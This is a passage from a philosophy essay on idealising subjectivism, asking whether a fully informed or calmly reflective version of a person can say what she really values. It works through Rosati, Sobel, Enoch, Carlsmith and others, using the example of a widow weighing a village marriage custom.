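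Watson's standard excludes more than Frankfurt's. Some desires make a person judge a thing good only while the desire lasts, and Watson instead counts his calmer judgement before and afterwards. Watson also separates values from habits of upbringing. A man who learned as a child that divorce is always wicked may feel guilty at the thought of it even though he sees no justification for staying married, and this aversion isn't one of his values. The standard doesn't exclude judgements based on false beliefs, since a person can make them calmly and honestly.

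### What the idealising is for

All of these accounts idealise a person's present state of mind to some extent, even if only by counting what she values in a calm moment or what she endorses. Dale Dorsey argues that subjectivists are right to idealise but mostly misunderstand how to do it. He thinks both critics and defenders of the usual appeal to full information have overlooked that idealisation can play very different roles in a subjectivist theory.

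The widow's case suggests one such difference. Giving her a book of foreign law adds information that her present outlook lacks, while waiting for her panic to pass and asking which of her aims she would defend tells us more about the outlook she already has. A standard could rely entirely on the second approach and still idealise, and the values it identified would be ones she holds today. The two approaches can overlap, though, since learning that the property law does not exist might show her that she never cared about the property itself, only about her son's security.

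### How open to be while reflecting

People who want humanity to reflect for a long time before making irreversible decisions have debated on internet forums how to reflect. One contributor describes a range from conservative reflection, which protects existing convictions, to open-minded reflection, which postpones forming any. He thinks neither extreme suits most people.

Someone at the conservative extreme has made up her mind and has nothing to gain from reflecting. That is risky, because intelligent and otherwise decent people have often failed to notice moral catastrophes in their own time, and few of us can be sure that we know all the options. At the other extreme, a person who keeps every question open never reaches an answer, so she has to become more conservative to finish. If there are moral truths to find, she should do so when she knows enough to recognise them, but if there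 are none, no particular moment is the right one. Staying open is also a commitment, because she is choosing to trust the process of reflection more than her present convictions.

The contributor compares this with athletic fitness. A marathon runner and a sprinter aim for different kinds of body, and neither is wrong about what fitness is. Similarly, someone who understands the moral options well may choose one without expecting everyone to agree. She can also settle some questions and leave others open. For example, she might be certain that she wants to devote much of her life to helping others, but undecided about which creatures are conscious.

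A critic asked how anyone could safely form a conviction when a persuasive argument against it might turn up tomorrow. The only protection he could think of was refusing to hear or consider such arguments, which seemed dangerous. The contributor replied that he meant something much weaker. A person with a conviction is very confident that she won't change her mind, but she can stay open to changing it in ways she would endorse. She might not care much if her friends pressured her into liking beetroot, but she would regard it as a serious loss if the same pressure changed her moral convictions.

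Another participant doubts that people who praise reflection all mean the same thing by it. He approves of reflection about facts, because it helps people get what they want, and he accepts narrow philosophical work such as comparing two possible outcomes in detail. But he sees no canonical way to reflect on vaguer questions, such as whether we really value happiness. Ruling out deception and ulterior motives still leaves many possible procedures, so he expects that anyone who tries to extrapolate a person's values will have to make some arbitrary choice.

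Someone replied that experience, books and long conversations do give people insight into such questions, if they put in the time. This is a good reason to reflect, but it doesn't answer the doubt, because different books and conversations might lead to different insights. The doubt also applies to loose standards, since somebody has to decide how calm a person must be and whether she gets an hour or a weekend to reflect. But these choices usually matter less, because she has less opportunity to move away from where she started.

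### The case for looseness, and the problem of upbringing

The main attraction of loose standards is that they stay close to the person's starting point. The widow will recognise a value she endorses on a quiet afternoon as her own, but she may not recognise the values she would hold if she knew every relevant fact. Murphy (1999) reports the philosopher Connie Rosati's argument that learning enough to assess other ways of life would change a person so much that her new desires would have no authority over her old self. A loose standard largely avoids this problem, though Murphy does not treat the argument as decisive.

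Loose standards are also easier to apply, because they rely on a state of mind that people sometimes reach. We can ask the widow what she thinks on a calm day, ask again a month later, and see whether her behaviour fits her answers, but we cannot question an idealised person such as Lonnie-Plus. Sobel, who defends idealising, mentions the common complaint that it would be impossible to know much about what a highly idealised person would want. Loose standards still involve some guesswork, since self-deception is hard to detect in others and perhaps harder to detect in oneself.

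A further argument, from the forum debates, is that someone with no firm views has little to lose by deferring to a long reflection procedure, but someone with solid convictions might lose them to a process that nobody understands well, which would be a real loss by her present standards. Conservative reflection lets her work out the details where she is uncertain without putting her convictions at risk.

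Adaptive preferences are a problem for all three arguments, as they were for calm reflection, which may simply approve whatever values upbringing or propaganda instilled. A person will recognise such values as her own, report them consistently and be reluctant to lose them, even if they depend on a lie. In *On the limits of idealized values*, Carlsmith says that a key aim of idealising, at least for him, is to make sense of how someone can ask what they should value and get the answer wrong. Under a looser standard, fewer answers can count as wrong.

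How much this matters depends on the standard. The table shows whether three things would count as a woman's values under each standard: a craving, a refusal to vaccinate her children that depends entirely on a false rumour, and a reverence for the flag that she learned through years of school ceremonies. She would defend the last two on a calm day.

| Standard | A craving she wishes she did not have | A refusal that depends on a false rumour | Reverence for the flag |
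|---|---|---|---|
| Lewis | No | No, if an accurate picture exposes the mistake | Yes, if she would still want to want it |
| Williams | It remains a motive, though others may outweigh it | No | Yes, unless deliberation undermines it |
| Rawls, narrow | Not covered, since a craving is not a judgement | Yes, if it fits her other judgements | Yes, if it fits her other judgements |
| Rawls, wide | Not covered | No, if the arguments expose the mistake | *Not settled* |
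| Watson | No | Yes | Yes |
| Frankfurt | No | Yes, if she wants to act on it | Yes, if she wants to act on it |

The problem is most serious in the middle column, since the woman would probably disown her refusal if she learned that the rumour was false. But correcting her false belief does not require a strict standard. Williams's account requires that correction while still starting from the motives she has, and we could add the same requirement to Watson's or Frankfurt's account without asking anyone to deliberate for years.

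Her reverence for the flag is less of a problem for loose standards. The ceremonies caused it, but other people's values also have causes, including the values of anyone who thinks she should give this one up. Watson observes that a person can only reject one set of ends and principles from the standpoint of another that she accepts. If none of her other values count against revering the flag, she has no grounds of her own to stop. More information may not change her mind if she learned the attachment early enough for it to resist the facts.

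Propaganda is hardest to deal with when it shapes how someone decides what to believe. Suppose the woman also learned at school that foreigners lie and that doubt is disloyal. Williams's condition would still correct her false beliefs, but she, like the fanatics discussed earlier, might not accept the resulting values as hers.

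## Arguments over whether an idealised self can speak for the actual person

When the widow learns that the foreign property law does not exist, she can see for herself why she should give up a value that depended on it. It is harder to explain why she should defer to an imaginary version of herself who knows everything about every life she might have led. Most objections to giving this idealised self authority apply only if it is fully informed, but Enoch's and Carlsmith's apply to any idealisation, even one that only gives her an hour of calm.

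### Many ways to picture the same facts

Brandt's test requires a person to bring facts to mind as vividly as possible. Velleman (1988) objected that the facts don't settle how she should represent them. The argument has four steps:

1. What a person wants after considering some facts depends partly on how she represents them, such as in words, figures or images.
2. She can represent the same facts accurately in many ways, and some of these would leave her with different desires.
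3. Nothing in the facts makes one of these ways the right one.
4. Therefore, the question of what she would want if she vividly grasped the facts may have no single answer.

A surgeon can tell a patient that 90 out of 100 people survive an operation, or that 10 out of 100 die. The statements are equivalent, but a patient might agree to the operation after hearing the first and refuse after hearing the second. A widow whose son is moving abroad could picture the move as an empty chair at her kitchen table or as a four-hour train journey. The chair is more vivid, but the journey tells her more about how often she will see him.

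The natural reply is that the idealised person should consider every accurate representation. The patient can easily hear both figures. The widow can think about both the chair and the train, but she still has to give each some amount of attention, and there is no further fact about how long she ought to spend on the chair. A defender of full information could instead count only the desires she would have however she pictured the facts. This would leave some of her values under-defined, but they may in fact be under-defined.

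Velleman's argument weakens strict standards where they rely on vividness. It barely affects the requirement to correct false beliefs, since the widow will stop worrying about the property law whether she reads the statute or hears about it from a lawyer. Loose standards avoid the problem only by accepting whatever picture the person already has, which may be a poor one.

### Many lives in one mind

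Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argued that full information is unworkable as an account of well-being. Sobel later recalled one of his examples, a person who tries to learn what each of her possible first kisses would be like. After the first few, she can no longer experience a kiss as someone who has never kissed anyone. We can set out the general argument like this:

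1. To compare two lives fully, a person has to know what each would be like for her if she lived it.
2. What some experiences are like depends on not having had certain others.
3. So no single mind can know what all her possible lives would be like.
4. Full-information accounts define her good by the preferences of a mind that does know this.
5. Therefore, they rely on somebody who could not exist.

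We might try to stop one life from affecting how the idealised self experiences the next by making her forget each life before she samples another. But she has to remember them all at the end to compare them, and she would then remember her first kiss as someone who also remembers hundreds of others.

Rosati (1995), in *Full Information Accounts of the Good*, examines whether someone could survey very different lives, such as religious and secular ones, from a bird's-eye point of view. A nun may have a confidence in God that she never seriously questions. Someone who also vividly remembers a contented life without God may be unable to recover that confidence, and so may not know what the nun's life is like for her.

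Sobel also argued that our limits, which full information would remove, are part of what makes us value things as we do. Murphy quotes his remark that they play "a fundamental role in shaping our capacity to value", and compares it with the complaint that the imaginary choosers in Rawls's theory of justice are too detached from any particular life. The widow's attachment to her village, for example, may depend on having had only one home, and a woman who could remember growing up in a thousand villages might not be able to feel it.

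One reply is to assess each life separately instead of putting them all into one mind. As Sobel explains, some subjectivists, including Heathwood, measure how far each life satisfies the desires the person has in that life, and how intense those desires are, then compare the totals. This may rescue a desire theory of welfare, but it doesn't help us identify what the widow values now, because the fact that she would be well satisfied as a nun doesn't show that she values being one.

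Another reply is that the account needn't rank every pair of lives. A definition of baldness can be useful without settling whether every person is bald, and a definition of a person's good might also leave some comparisons open. This is a fair answer to the demand for a complete ranking, but the nun's case is harder to dismiss as borderline, because the choice between faith and secular life may be the most important a person makes.

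The most effective reply is to require the idealised self to know less. The widow can imagine having a foreign daughter-in-law without imagining life as a nun or a sailor. Lewis's condition, vivid acquaintance with the thing in question, is closer to this weaker requirement than Railton's complete knowledge is. So the argument is a strong objection to a standard that requires knowledge of all possible lives, but a weak one to a standard that requires a person to understand the options she faces.

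### A better-informed stranger

Loeb (1995) traces the appeal of full-information theories to two intuitions. The internalist intuition is that a person's good must be connected to what can motivate her. The epistemic intuition is that she can be wrong about her good because she doesn't know enough. Full information seems to satisfy both, since it keeps her motives and adds the missing knowledge. But the intuitions conflict if enough knowledge would replace her motives, because the theory would then define her good by motives the actual person doesn't have.

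Loeb, Velleman, Rosati and Sobel all doubted that anyone could have a perfect forecast of all the options. Sobel says they all assumed that full-information accounts would be weaker if no such forecast was possible. A defender can reply to Loeb by giving the idealised self only the added knowledge that bears on a choice the actual person faces, which makes it less likely that the person's motives will be replaced. This reply gives up the most demanding version of the strict standard.

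Rosati's argument about authority, mentioned earlier in support of loose standards, takes the conflict further. In a review that shares the full title of her article, *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, Norlin (1995) reports her starting point, which is the first premise here:

1. A person's good must connect with what she cares about.
2. Learning what very different lives are like would change her concerns and character as well as her beliefs.
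3. The person she became might care about things that mean nothing to her now.
4. Therefore, the fact that this person would want something does not by itself give her a reason to want it.

Murphy compares this with Ronald Dworkin's question about Rawls, which was why an agreement between imaginary people should bind real ones.

Rosati also argues that full-information accounts identify a person with her current motivations, even though these may conflict with her ideals about what kind of person to be. In *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, Beaulieu replies that we should count those ideals among her motivations. If the widow wants to be less suspicious of strangers, for example, her idealised self should take that into account. This gives her some say over how she changes. Beaulieu's reply doesn't help if full information would change her ideals as well.

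Arguing that the idealised self is still the same person also doesn't help much. Carlsmith points out that an idealising subjectivist could avoid the question of strict identity by relying on psychological continuity. But continuity allows for enormous change. He imagines "galaxy Joe", a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. Galaxy Joe's ideal world is full of light bouncing between tiny mirror-like machines, and computes something he can't explain to the original Joe. He says that it is a little like happiness, though probably not conscious, and that creating a world of happy puppies instead would be a terrible mistake.

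Carlsmith stipulates that he would agree with galaxy Joe, his idealised self, if he went through the same process. But he can't tell now whether galaxy Joe has seen something precious or gone badly wrong, and he doubts that there has to be an answer. He also asks whether we should consult a dog's galaxy-brained successor before deciding whether to put the dog down. If that seems absurd, a defender of full information has to explain why an equally large change would give a human's idealised self authority over the actual person.

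Rosati's argument is strongest against standards that allow unlimited change, because correcting one false belief rarely makes anyone a stranger to herself. People do sometimes change a great deal after learning one fact, such as that a parent lied about who they are, but they can usually explain afterwards why the fact mattered to them.

### An adviser who wants things for someone else

Railton's adviser was supposed to prevent some of these problems. An idealised self with vast knowledge might enjoy mathematical problems that the actual person could not understand, but she needn't recommend them to that person. The widow's idealised self can also recognise that the widow is afraid of being alone, even if she no longer has that fear herself.

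Treating the idealised self as an adviser works well for Lonnie, the dehydrated traveller, because he and his adviser both want him to feel better, and she knows how. It works less well when the advice is about what to aim for. The adviser still has to represent the facts in some way, so Velleman's problem remains, and she still has to know what the lives she recommends are like, so Sobel's does too. Even if she sincerely wants the best for the widow, her view of what is best may come from concerns that the widow doesn't share, which is also a risk with Galaxy Joe's advice.

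The idealised adviser may also lack sympathy for the actual person. If she is used to vast knowledge and imagination, she might regard an ordinary human life as we would regard life after severe brain damage, and might even want it to end. We could stipulate that she is kind and respects the actual person's outlook, but these would be extra conditions, since information alone doesn't guarantee either attitude.

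Another difficulty is how the actual person could come to have the recommended desire. A good adviser would not want her to acquire it irrationally, so she needs a rational way to acquire it. Usually the adviser could provide one by telling her something that gives her a reason. For example, a pharmacist can tell Lonnie that he is dehydrated. But Galaxy Joe has nothing of that kind to tell Carlsmith, who would have to adopt the new desire on trust.

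The adviser model is most convincing when the adviser recommends only what she could explain. But an adviser limited in this way is closer to a well-informed friend than to Lonnie-Plus, so the reply defends idealisation by requiring less of it.

### When vivid facts make a desire worse

The philosopher Allan Gibbard, in *Wise Choices, Apt Feelings* (1990), questioned whether vivid information always improves a desire. He describes a man who would be disgusted by eating with other people if he vividly pictured what was happening inside their bodies, and an honest civil servant who would take bribes if he vividly imagined what the money could buy. Neither man would need to believe anything false. If full information determined what they really valued, these changes would count as corrections. Most of us think they would not, so vivid and accurate information cannot be enough to determine what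 a person really values.

Railton's adviser helps with the first man's case. Although the adviser has lost his own appetite, he could still want his actual self to go on enjoying dinner with friends, and would advise him not to think about digestion. The civil servant's case is harder, because if his fully informed self has come to want the money, that self may want him to take it.

A defender can reply that this man's picture is incomplete. He has vividly imagined a new house but not the family who lost a permit because they couldn't pay him. That may well be the problem, but we then have to decide how vividly he should imagine each, and requiring accuracy doesn't settle that. If we choose the balance that keeps him honest, we are assuming that honesty is what he really values.

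Carlsmith gives similar cases in which information changes a person's aims. In one, a novel regularly turns its readers into egoists, although it contains no falsehoods or errors of logic. An altruist learns that it would do the same to her. She regards this as brainwashing, but after reading the novel she would regard it as insight. If full information includes reading every novel, she will become an egoist in the course of acquiring it.

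We might rule out influences that would work whatever their message, such as an orator who could convince an audience of anything, but this test would exclude some attachments that people rightly regard as their own. People love their home town, for example, but would have loved a different town if they had grown up there. The test would also admit some influences that people fear, such as a novel whose effect might depend on its content.

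These cases suggest that calm reflection is a better guide to a person's values than vivid imagination. The civil servant still values honesty when he thinks calmly about what he is prepared to defend, which is Watson's test. The cases also show why someone might reasonably refuse to consider a temptation in detail. But the same refusal would protect a fanatic from evidence about the people he despises, so we can't assume that avoiding a fact is always harmless.

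Sobel discusses another of Gibbard's examples, a perfectly coherent anorexic who cannot bear to be plump enough to stay alive. In this example, information fails to remove a bad desire rather than creating one. Like that of Rawls's man who counts blades of grass, her case is mainly a problem for a theory of her welfare, because she may really value thinness above her own life.

### Enoch's watch

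The objections so far concern how far to idealise. In *Why Idealize?* (2005), the source of the watch analogy, Enoch asked what entitles a subjectivist to do it at all:

1. We improve the conditions for reading a watch because the time is independent of the reading.
2. Subjectivists hold that a person's desires make things good for her, so there is no independent truth about her good to track.
3. They have no other good reason for improving her desires before consulting them.
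4. Therefore, their idealisation is unjustified.

The third premise needs the most defence. As Sobel explains, Enoch considers the possible reasons one at a time. Idealised desires may give more plausible verdicts than actual ones, but Enoch thinks a theory needs more support than this, since we could construct many theories that fit the same verdicts. He also rejects the appeal to people's habit of seeking information when in doubt. He attributes this habit to an implicit belief in independent values.

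He concludes that subjectivists face a dilemma. Actual desires fit their theory naturally but give hopeless results, while idealised desires give better results but subjectivists have no good reason to use them unless they assume that subjectivism is false. He makes an exception for subjectivists who openly propose to revise our ordinary idea of value. Sobel says that many subjectivists were doing this anyway, so the exception weakens the conclusion.

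Sobel's main reply is that a desire based on a false picture of an option is in a sense not a desire for that option. Informed desires therefore deserve priority because they are based on what their objects are actually like, and a subjectivist can accept this without believing in independent values.

He also disputes Enoch's claim that subjectivists have a natural reason to favour actual desires, which is that these desires keep a person's good connected to her. Someone who has never tried butter pecan ice cream is not alienated from it if she would love the taste, and people who ask locals where to eat don't feel threatened by the desires they will have once they know the answer. People also reject some of their own actual desires, so giving authority to all of them is a poor way to avoid alienation.

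Another possible answer, from the philosopher Donald Hubin, is that information should only show people how to get what they already want for its own sake. This covers the woman who wants to drink petrol because she thinks it is gin. Enoch thinks Hubin's answer faces the same challenge, because Hubin also has to explain why some actual desires count and others don't. Sobel gives information a larger role than Hubin does, allowing it to change what a person wants for its own sake.

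A comparison with colour shows that idealisation and dependence on human responses can go together. Suppose that being red consists in looking red to people. We would still need to specify the light and the observer, because a tomato looks grey at dusk. We can specify daylight and normal eyesight without believing that the tomato has a colour independent of how it looks. The comparison supports only modest idealisation, though, since nobody defines red by how things would look to an observer with unlimited powers of vision. People also agree much more about good light for seeing colours than about good conditions for forming values.

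Enoch responded to Sobel in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*. Sobel's reply still seems to succeed against the claim that subjectivists have no reason at all to idealise, because it gives them a reason to make sure a person understands what she is choosing.

How much idealisation a person needs to understand an option accurately depends on the option. For ice cream, a clean palate and a spoonful are enough. An accurate understanding of a marriage would cover years of life with another family, and Sobel uses Sidgwick's demanding phrase "perfect forecast". But even a perfect forecast of one option requires less than knowing every fact or surveying every possible life. Sobel notes that Williams and Lewis asked for less than full information, presumably because a person doesn't need every truth to understand what an option would be like.

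Sobel's reasoning also doesn't directly support requiring years of deliberation or requiring all of someone's desires to cohere. Either might help a person understand an option, but if she already understands it, the requirement needs another defence. Sobel mentions one, that a more informed person is more rational, but sets it aside as further from the spirit of existing subjectivist theories. His reply therefore supports correcting errors and imagining the options well, which is more than a calm hour would provide but much less than the strictest standards require.

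### Who chooses the procedure?

Even if subjectivists may idealise, they have to decide how. Carlsmith illustrates the problem with Clippy, a robot whose programmers have written "maximize paperclips" into a slot that holds its goals. We could learn what Clippy values by reading the slot, and improve Clippy by adding knowledge without changing the slot. Humans have a tangle of desires, habits and beliefs instead of a slot, and idealising subjectivists want their procedure to turn this tangle into a set of values. They can't require the procedure to preserve a person's values, because they are using it to say what those values are.

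His argument, in outline, is this:

1. The procedure determines which of a person's attitudes count as her values.
2. The facts don't single out one procedure, so her attitudes have to do it.
3. If her actual attitudes choose it, some of them gain authority over the others without having been tested themselves.
4. If her idealised attitudes choose it, we need a procedure to find out what those are, which is the problem we started with.
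5. Therefore, her choice of procedure is either unearned or circular.

One objection to the second premise is that full information is the obvious choice. Carlsmith replies that if imperfect knowledge can't determine what a person should want for its own sake, as many subjectivists believe, then perfect knowledge can't either. A fully informed person still has to decide how much weight to give simple principles relative to particular intuitions, and whether she judges better when calm or when passionate. Some people also have little interest in the truth and would choose to deceive themselves, so we would need a reason to force information on their idealised selves.

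Using a person's actual attitudes brings other difficulties, because she may be as divided about how to reflect as she is about what to value. Asking her to resolve this by the best method is like asking a group that disagrees about voting systems to settle the disagreement by voting under the best system. Watson's objection to Frankfurt applies here too. In Carlsmith's example, someone wants a co-worker to suffer and also wants to be free of that desire, but we still need a reason to favour the second desire.

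If a person's present approval of a way of reflecting is treated as final, it may also be impossible for her to be wrong about it. Suppose she later finds that reflecting this way would make her give up something she cherishes. She might reasonably conclude that the procedure is flawed, but treating her earlier approval as final rules this out.

An idealised self can approve of almost anything. Someone brainwashed into wanting paperclips may look back on the brainwashing as the moment she understood what matters. We could add a stage to check the result, then another to check that stage. Carlsmith imagines defining his values by what ten copies of himself would conclude after a thousand years, then asks why he shouldn't use a hundred copies or a billion years.

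The choice can be hard even for ordinary values. Joe Carlsmith often imagines a "ghost" version of himself that can travel anywhere in space and time, and supposes that it would gradually care less about what happens to Joe in particular. The writer Wei Dai asked what such a ghost should do with Joe's desire for status, and was not persuaded that his own idealised self should lose interest in status. Carlsmith finds it natural for the ghost's distant view to weaken that desire. Someone else could regard the weakening as a distortion, and neither could settle the disagreement by pointing to a fact.

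The argument also applies to loose standards, since we can't justify trusting the widow's views on a quiet afternoon over her views on a sleepless night by saying that, in the afternoon, she prefers her afternoon views. But a strict standard requires many more choices about which state of mind to trust, and each could replace values that would otherwise have survived.

Carlsmith gives up the idea that some idealised self already has the final say. He treats idealised selves as advisers, and the person has to decide which of them to trust. A friend was distressed that his idealised self might resemble Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. Carlsmith replies that the friend can reject that self and the parts of him that would produce it. Carlsmith trusts his own idealised self, which he imagines as a ghost, partly because it is limited. In the simplest version, the ghost is not much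 cleverer than he is and cannot alter itself, so he feels he knows what he is dealing with.

Letting the actual person overrule every idealised self restores that person's authority, but it then requires another explanation of how people can be wrong about their own values. Carlsmith was attracted to idealisation because it explained such mistakes. He thinks that choices of this kind create values and are in a sense infallible. He also thinks they can be more than arbitrary picks, though he says he hasn't worked out how.

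### Small steps and an interim view

The researcher Paul Christiano agreed with Carlsmith that idealisation doesn't work well as a definition of what is good, but defended it as a useful heuristic. People who are busy avoiding disasters and competing with each other are in a poor position to work out what is good. But they may be able to describe a slightly better situation, without those pressures, and trust the people in it to decide how to improve things further. Change would then happen in small steps, with the people at each step approving the next.

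Suppose the widow sleeps properly for a week. She then decides she should find out about the law in the bride's country, and after reading about it she decides to visit. She doesn't have to describe a perfect version of herself in advance. Each decision is made by a version of her who is only a little better placed to decide than the one before, and who can still explain her reasons to that earlier self.

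This is a good answer to Carlsmith's endless checks, because the process can begin without anyone specifying its last stage. It also reduces the problem of strangeness, since no step requires the widow to trust somebody she can't understand. But a chain of small approvals can still lead to an outcome she would have refused if she had seen the whole route at the start. She may approve of a visit, then as a visitor approve of moving abroad, and then as an emigrant approve of forgetting the village. We could prevent this by letting her veto later stages, but the veto would also prevent her from learning anything she now finds unwelcome.

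Christiano accepted that even simple steps involve value judgements, because a person's desires conflict and different ways of improving her situation may strengthen some of them at the expense of others. He compared this to a group in which the first changes alter the balance of power. He also thought the simple heuristic would soon stop being useful, because once people have fixed their most urgent and obvious problems, they have to ask which further idealisations are best, and eventually what is good.

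Another participant was willing to trust a wiser version of himself within the normal human range, but not beyond it. He thought the cues we use to judge whether someone is thinking well depend on human minds staying roughly as they are. If he is right, each small step towards an idealised self may look as sound as the last even after those cues have stopped working. Small steps therefore support a moderate standard well, but give little reason to accept the strictest one.

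Wei Dai suggested treating idealising subjectivism as an "interim" metaethics, a placeholder until we understand what morality is. He compared it with the view that we should believe whatever an idealised version of us would believe about mathematics and science. That view is an unattractive theory of mathematics now that better ones exist, but it might have served people well when they were more confused about the subject.

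The circularity matters less on this suggestion, because a placeholder doesn't have to explain what makes things valuable. A person can also use it while she is unsure whether realism is true. Carlsmith once held a similar view, since reflection seemed worthwhile to him whether or not realism is true. He reasoned that even if independent values exist and idealised people might miss them, reflection is still the best available way to look for them.

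He has since become less satisfied with this. He argues that questions about the nature of value affect too many other moral questions to be set aside, and that "do your idealisation procedure" is not a well-defined instruction. Wei Dai remains more agnostic. Carlsmith counts realists' inability to explain how we would come to know independent values as evidence against realism, but Wei Dai considers this evidence weak because there may be an explanation that humans are not yet clever enough to find.

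The interim view gives the widow a reason to avoid reflecting in ways she could not undo, though it doesn't settle whether she should reflect for an afternoon or a decade. If her present idea of good reflection is only a placeholder, she should be slow to let it permanently remove her attachment to the village, or permanently protect that attachment from criticism. She may need the attachment, or the ability to question it, once she has a better theory.

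## Models of reflection: whether it has a single outcome

A strict standard can identify one set of real values for a person only if her reflection would always lead to the same values. If it could lead to different values, depending perhaps on which book she read first, the standard yields several sets, and we need some further reason to call one of them hers.

In *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023) distinguish the intrapersonal question of whether reflection would lead one person to a unique result from the interpersonal question of whether it would lead different people to the same result. A strict standard for the widow's values requires only that her own reflection would lead to a unique result. Her values can be definite even if her neighbour, reflecting just as carefully, would end up with different ones.

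### How one person could end in several places

Carlsmith points out how much ordinary values depend on accidents. In one example, a man meets Suzy, who loves the Stoics, is keen on cryptocurrency and is about to start a medical residency. He moves to Delaware with her, reads Seneca and begins spending time with libertarians. If he had met somebody else that year, he might now care about different things. The outcome of idealised reflection could also depend on accidents. Even if he eventually read every book and had every relevant experience, the early ones might shape how he responded to the later ones.

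Some people compare uncertainty about their values to uncertainty about the result of a long calculation, where the answer already exists and they just haven't worked it out. Carlsmith replies that this assumes a person is already committed to a definite method for working out her values, which few people are. He imagines Bob, who wants to settle his values through a "moral parliament", in which representatives of different moral views debate and vote. The rules Bob would write for it might depend on the weather, what he ate for breakfast or what he had been reading. If we asked him which version of the rules best reflected his real plan, his answer might also depend on such things.

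Carlsmith considers two ways to respond to the possibility that different ways of reflecting lead to different values. One is to hope that nearly every sensible procedure gives the same result. The other is to tolerate some vagueness. He doubts that many of his possible idealised selves would want to fill the universe with helium or eat as many bricks as they could. If none of the plausible ones would, then spending his life eating bricks would be a mistake for him, even though those selves disagree about much else. This gives a modest version of the strict standard, on which a value is clearly a person's own if it survives every reasonable way of reflecting and clearly not if it survives none, while the status of values that survive only some remains open.

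Carlsmith doesn't think a person can settle the open questions about her values by looking harder for answers. Suppose someone believes that she should do whatever she would do with full information, and then she gets full information. Under her principle, she should now do whatever a person in exactly her position would do. But she is that person, so the principle gives her no answer. She has to decide something without consulting a further version of herself. Carlsmith concludes that people must partly create their values, throughout their reflection rather than in one last step. He says that idealising subjectivism has to be less like "realism-lite" and more like existentialism.

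A commenter objected to his suggestion that such choices are in a sense infallible, saying this was as odd as calling somebody's taste in food infallible. The commenter suggested that at some level the word "correct" no longer applies. This seems a better description, because it doesn't imply that the chooser got anything right. It also does less to undermine strict standards, because a person can still be mistaken about her values where reasonable procedures agree, and only has to create them where the procedures disagree.

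### Choices in setting up the reflection

*The “Moral Uncertainty” Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated* approaches the question of how often they would disagree by listing six judgements that someone would have to make in order to reflect at all, even in the ideal retreat with an AI adviser described earlier.

She could invite other people, which would prevent the loneliness mentioned earlier, but she may want to impress them, and she will probably grow more sympathetic to the values of the people she loves. She could also modify herself to improve her reasoning or gain new emotions, but she would first have to decide whether to trust the person she would become.

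The effect of competition is harder to judge. The essay draws on Wei Dai's observation that people's thinking is tied to competing for resources and to showing others that they are clever or loyal. Removing the competition might make her thinking purer, but it might also remove a safeguard. People who have to get by in ordinary life seldom adopt values they could not find the motivation to live by, so without competition her values might become more extreme.

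A retreat would also remove the sense of urgency. Some people devote their lives to helping others because they see more suffering than they could ever relieve. If the outside world is paused, nobody needs urgent help, and choosing values may feel more like a long-postponed personal project than a response to an emergency.

The remaining two are the order in which she meets new considerations and the way other people, or the adviser, phrase them.

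None of these choices has a neutral option. If the person doesn't decide whether to have company, for example, she will reflect alone. The essay also concludes that anyone who makes these choices is already forming convictions before the reflection starts, so it is hard to see why she shouldn't form some moral convictions equally early. Most of us have thought more about whether to help strangers than about how to arrange a series of virtual-reality experiments. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks long reflection lets a person avoid relying on her present judgement. But it doesn't show that her early convictions are sound, since she may be bad at both planning the reflection and forming moral convictions.

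The essay separates these choices from pitfalls that a careful person could in theory avoid. She might find the retreat so strange that she breaks down, or she might pick some values impulsively just to be finished. Copies of herself that she creates for an experiment might refuse to take part. Attackers could simulate her reflection to learn how to influence the result. She might lose herself in simulated pleasures, or meet an argument that works by exploiting a weakness in human minds. The adviser could also nudge her towards values it wrongly believed she had. It is unclear how much these dangers should count against long reflection, since she might equally make a mistake by deciding now.

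If the judgement calls affect the result, her values may be under-defined in two ways. She might finish with perfect information and still not know what to value. Or she might finish completely confident in her values every time, but those values might differ with small changes to the set-up. The second is easier to miss, because each time she would report that she had found her real values.

Being under-defined is a matter of degree, and the essay doesn't treat it as a defect in itself. Someone can knowingly leave a question open, or feel indifferent about matters on which experts disagree. Being under-defined becomes a problem if she puts off forming views only because she assumes the right answer will eventually appear, and would have acted differently if she had known it might not.

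### A small illustration of order and hardening

According to the essay, order could matter if a person's attachment to her principles grows stronger each time she brings her views into balance. Some invented numbers can illustrate this effect.

Suppose the widow's support for the village marriage custom starts at 0.5, and she endorses the custom if her support is above 0.5. She meets three considerations. Two are favourable: the custom keeps families close, and it lets parents find out about a future in-law. The other is unfavourable, because the custom pushed her cousin into a miserable marriage. Her convictions harden as she goes, so the first consideration she meets moves her support by 0.2, and each later one moves it by half as much as the one before (0.1, then 0.05).

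If she meets the two favourable considerations first, she ends at 0.5 + 0.2 + 0.1 − 0.05 = 0.75 and endorses the custom. If she meets the unfavourable one first, she ends at 0.5 − 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.05 = 0.45 and does not. Further reflection can't reverse either verdict, because all the steps after the third add up to only 0.05 (0.025 + 0.0125 + ...). The first total can never fall below 0.70, and the second can approach 0.5 but never exceed it.

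The result depends on how fast her convictions harden. The table compares halving with two other rules: in one, each step is a tenth smaller than the last, and in the other, every step is 0.2.

| Order of considerations | Each step half the last | Each step a tenth smaller | Equal steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| For, for, against | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| For, against, for | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| Against, for, for | 0.45 | 0.64 | 0.70 |

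With equal steps, the order makes no difference. With slow hardening, it changes the strength of her support but not her verdict. For these three considerations, order can change the verdict only if each step is less than about 62 per cent of the one before. But with equal steps, her view would always be open to reversal. Two more unfavourable considerations would take her from 0.70 to 0.30, and two favourable ones would bring her back. There would therefore be no final state in which to look for her real values.

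Correcting an error works differently if it undoes the error's effect. Suppose the widow hears the story about her cousin first, ends at 0.45, and then learns that the cousin was happy all along. If we treat this as one more favourable consideration, it adds only 0.025 and she still rejects the custom. If we instead remove the 0.2 that the false story took away, her support rises to 0.65 and she endorses it. A strict standard should therefore consider what she would value without the error, and not only what she would value after learning the truth later.

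### A formal model of reflective equilibrium

The illustration has only one value. In *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021) modeled a whole set of views, based on the method of reflective equilibrium described earlier. They wanted to find out whether that method, which philosophers usually describe in metaphors, could be stated exactly enough for a computer to follow.

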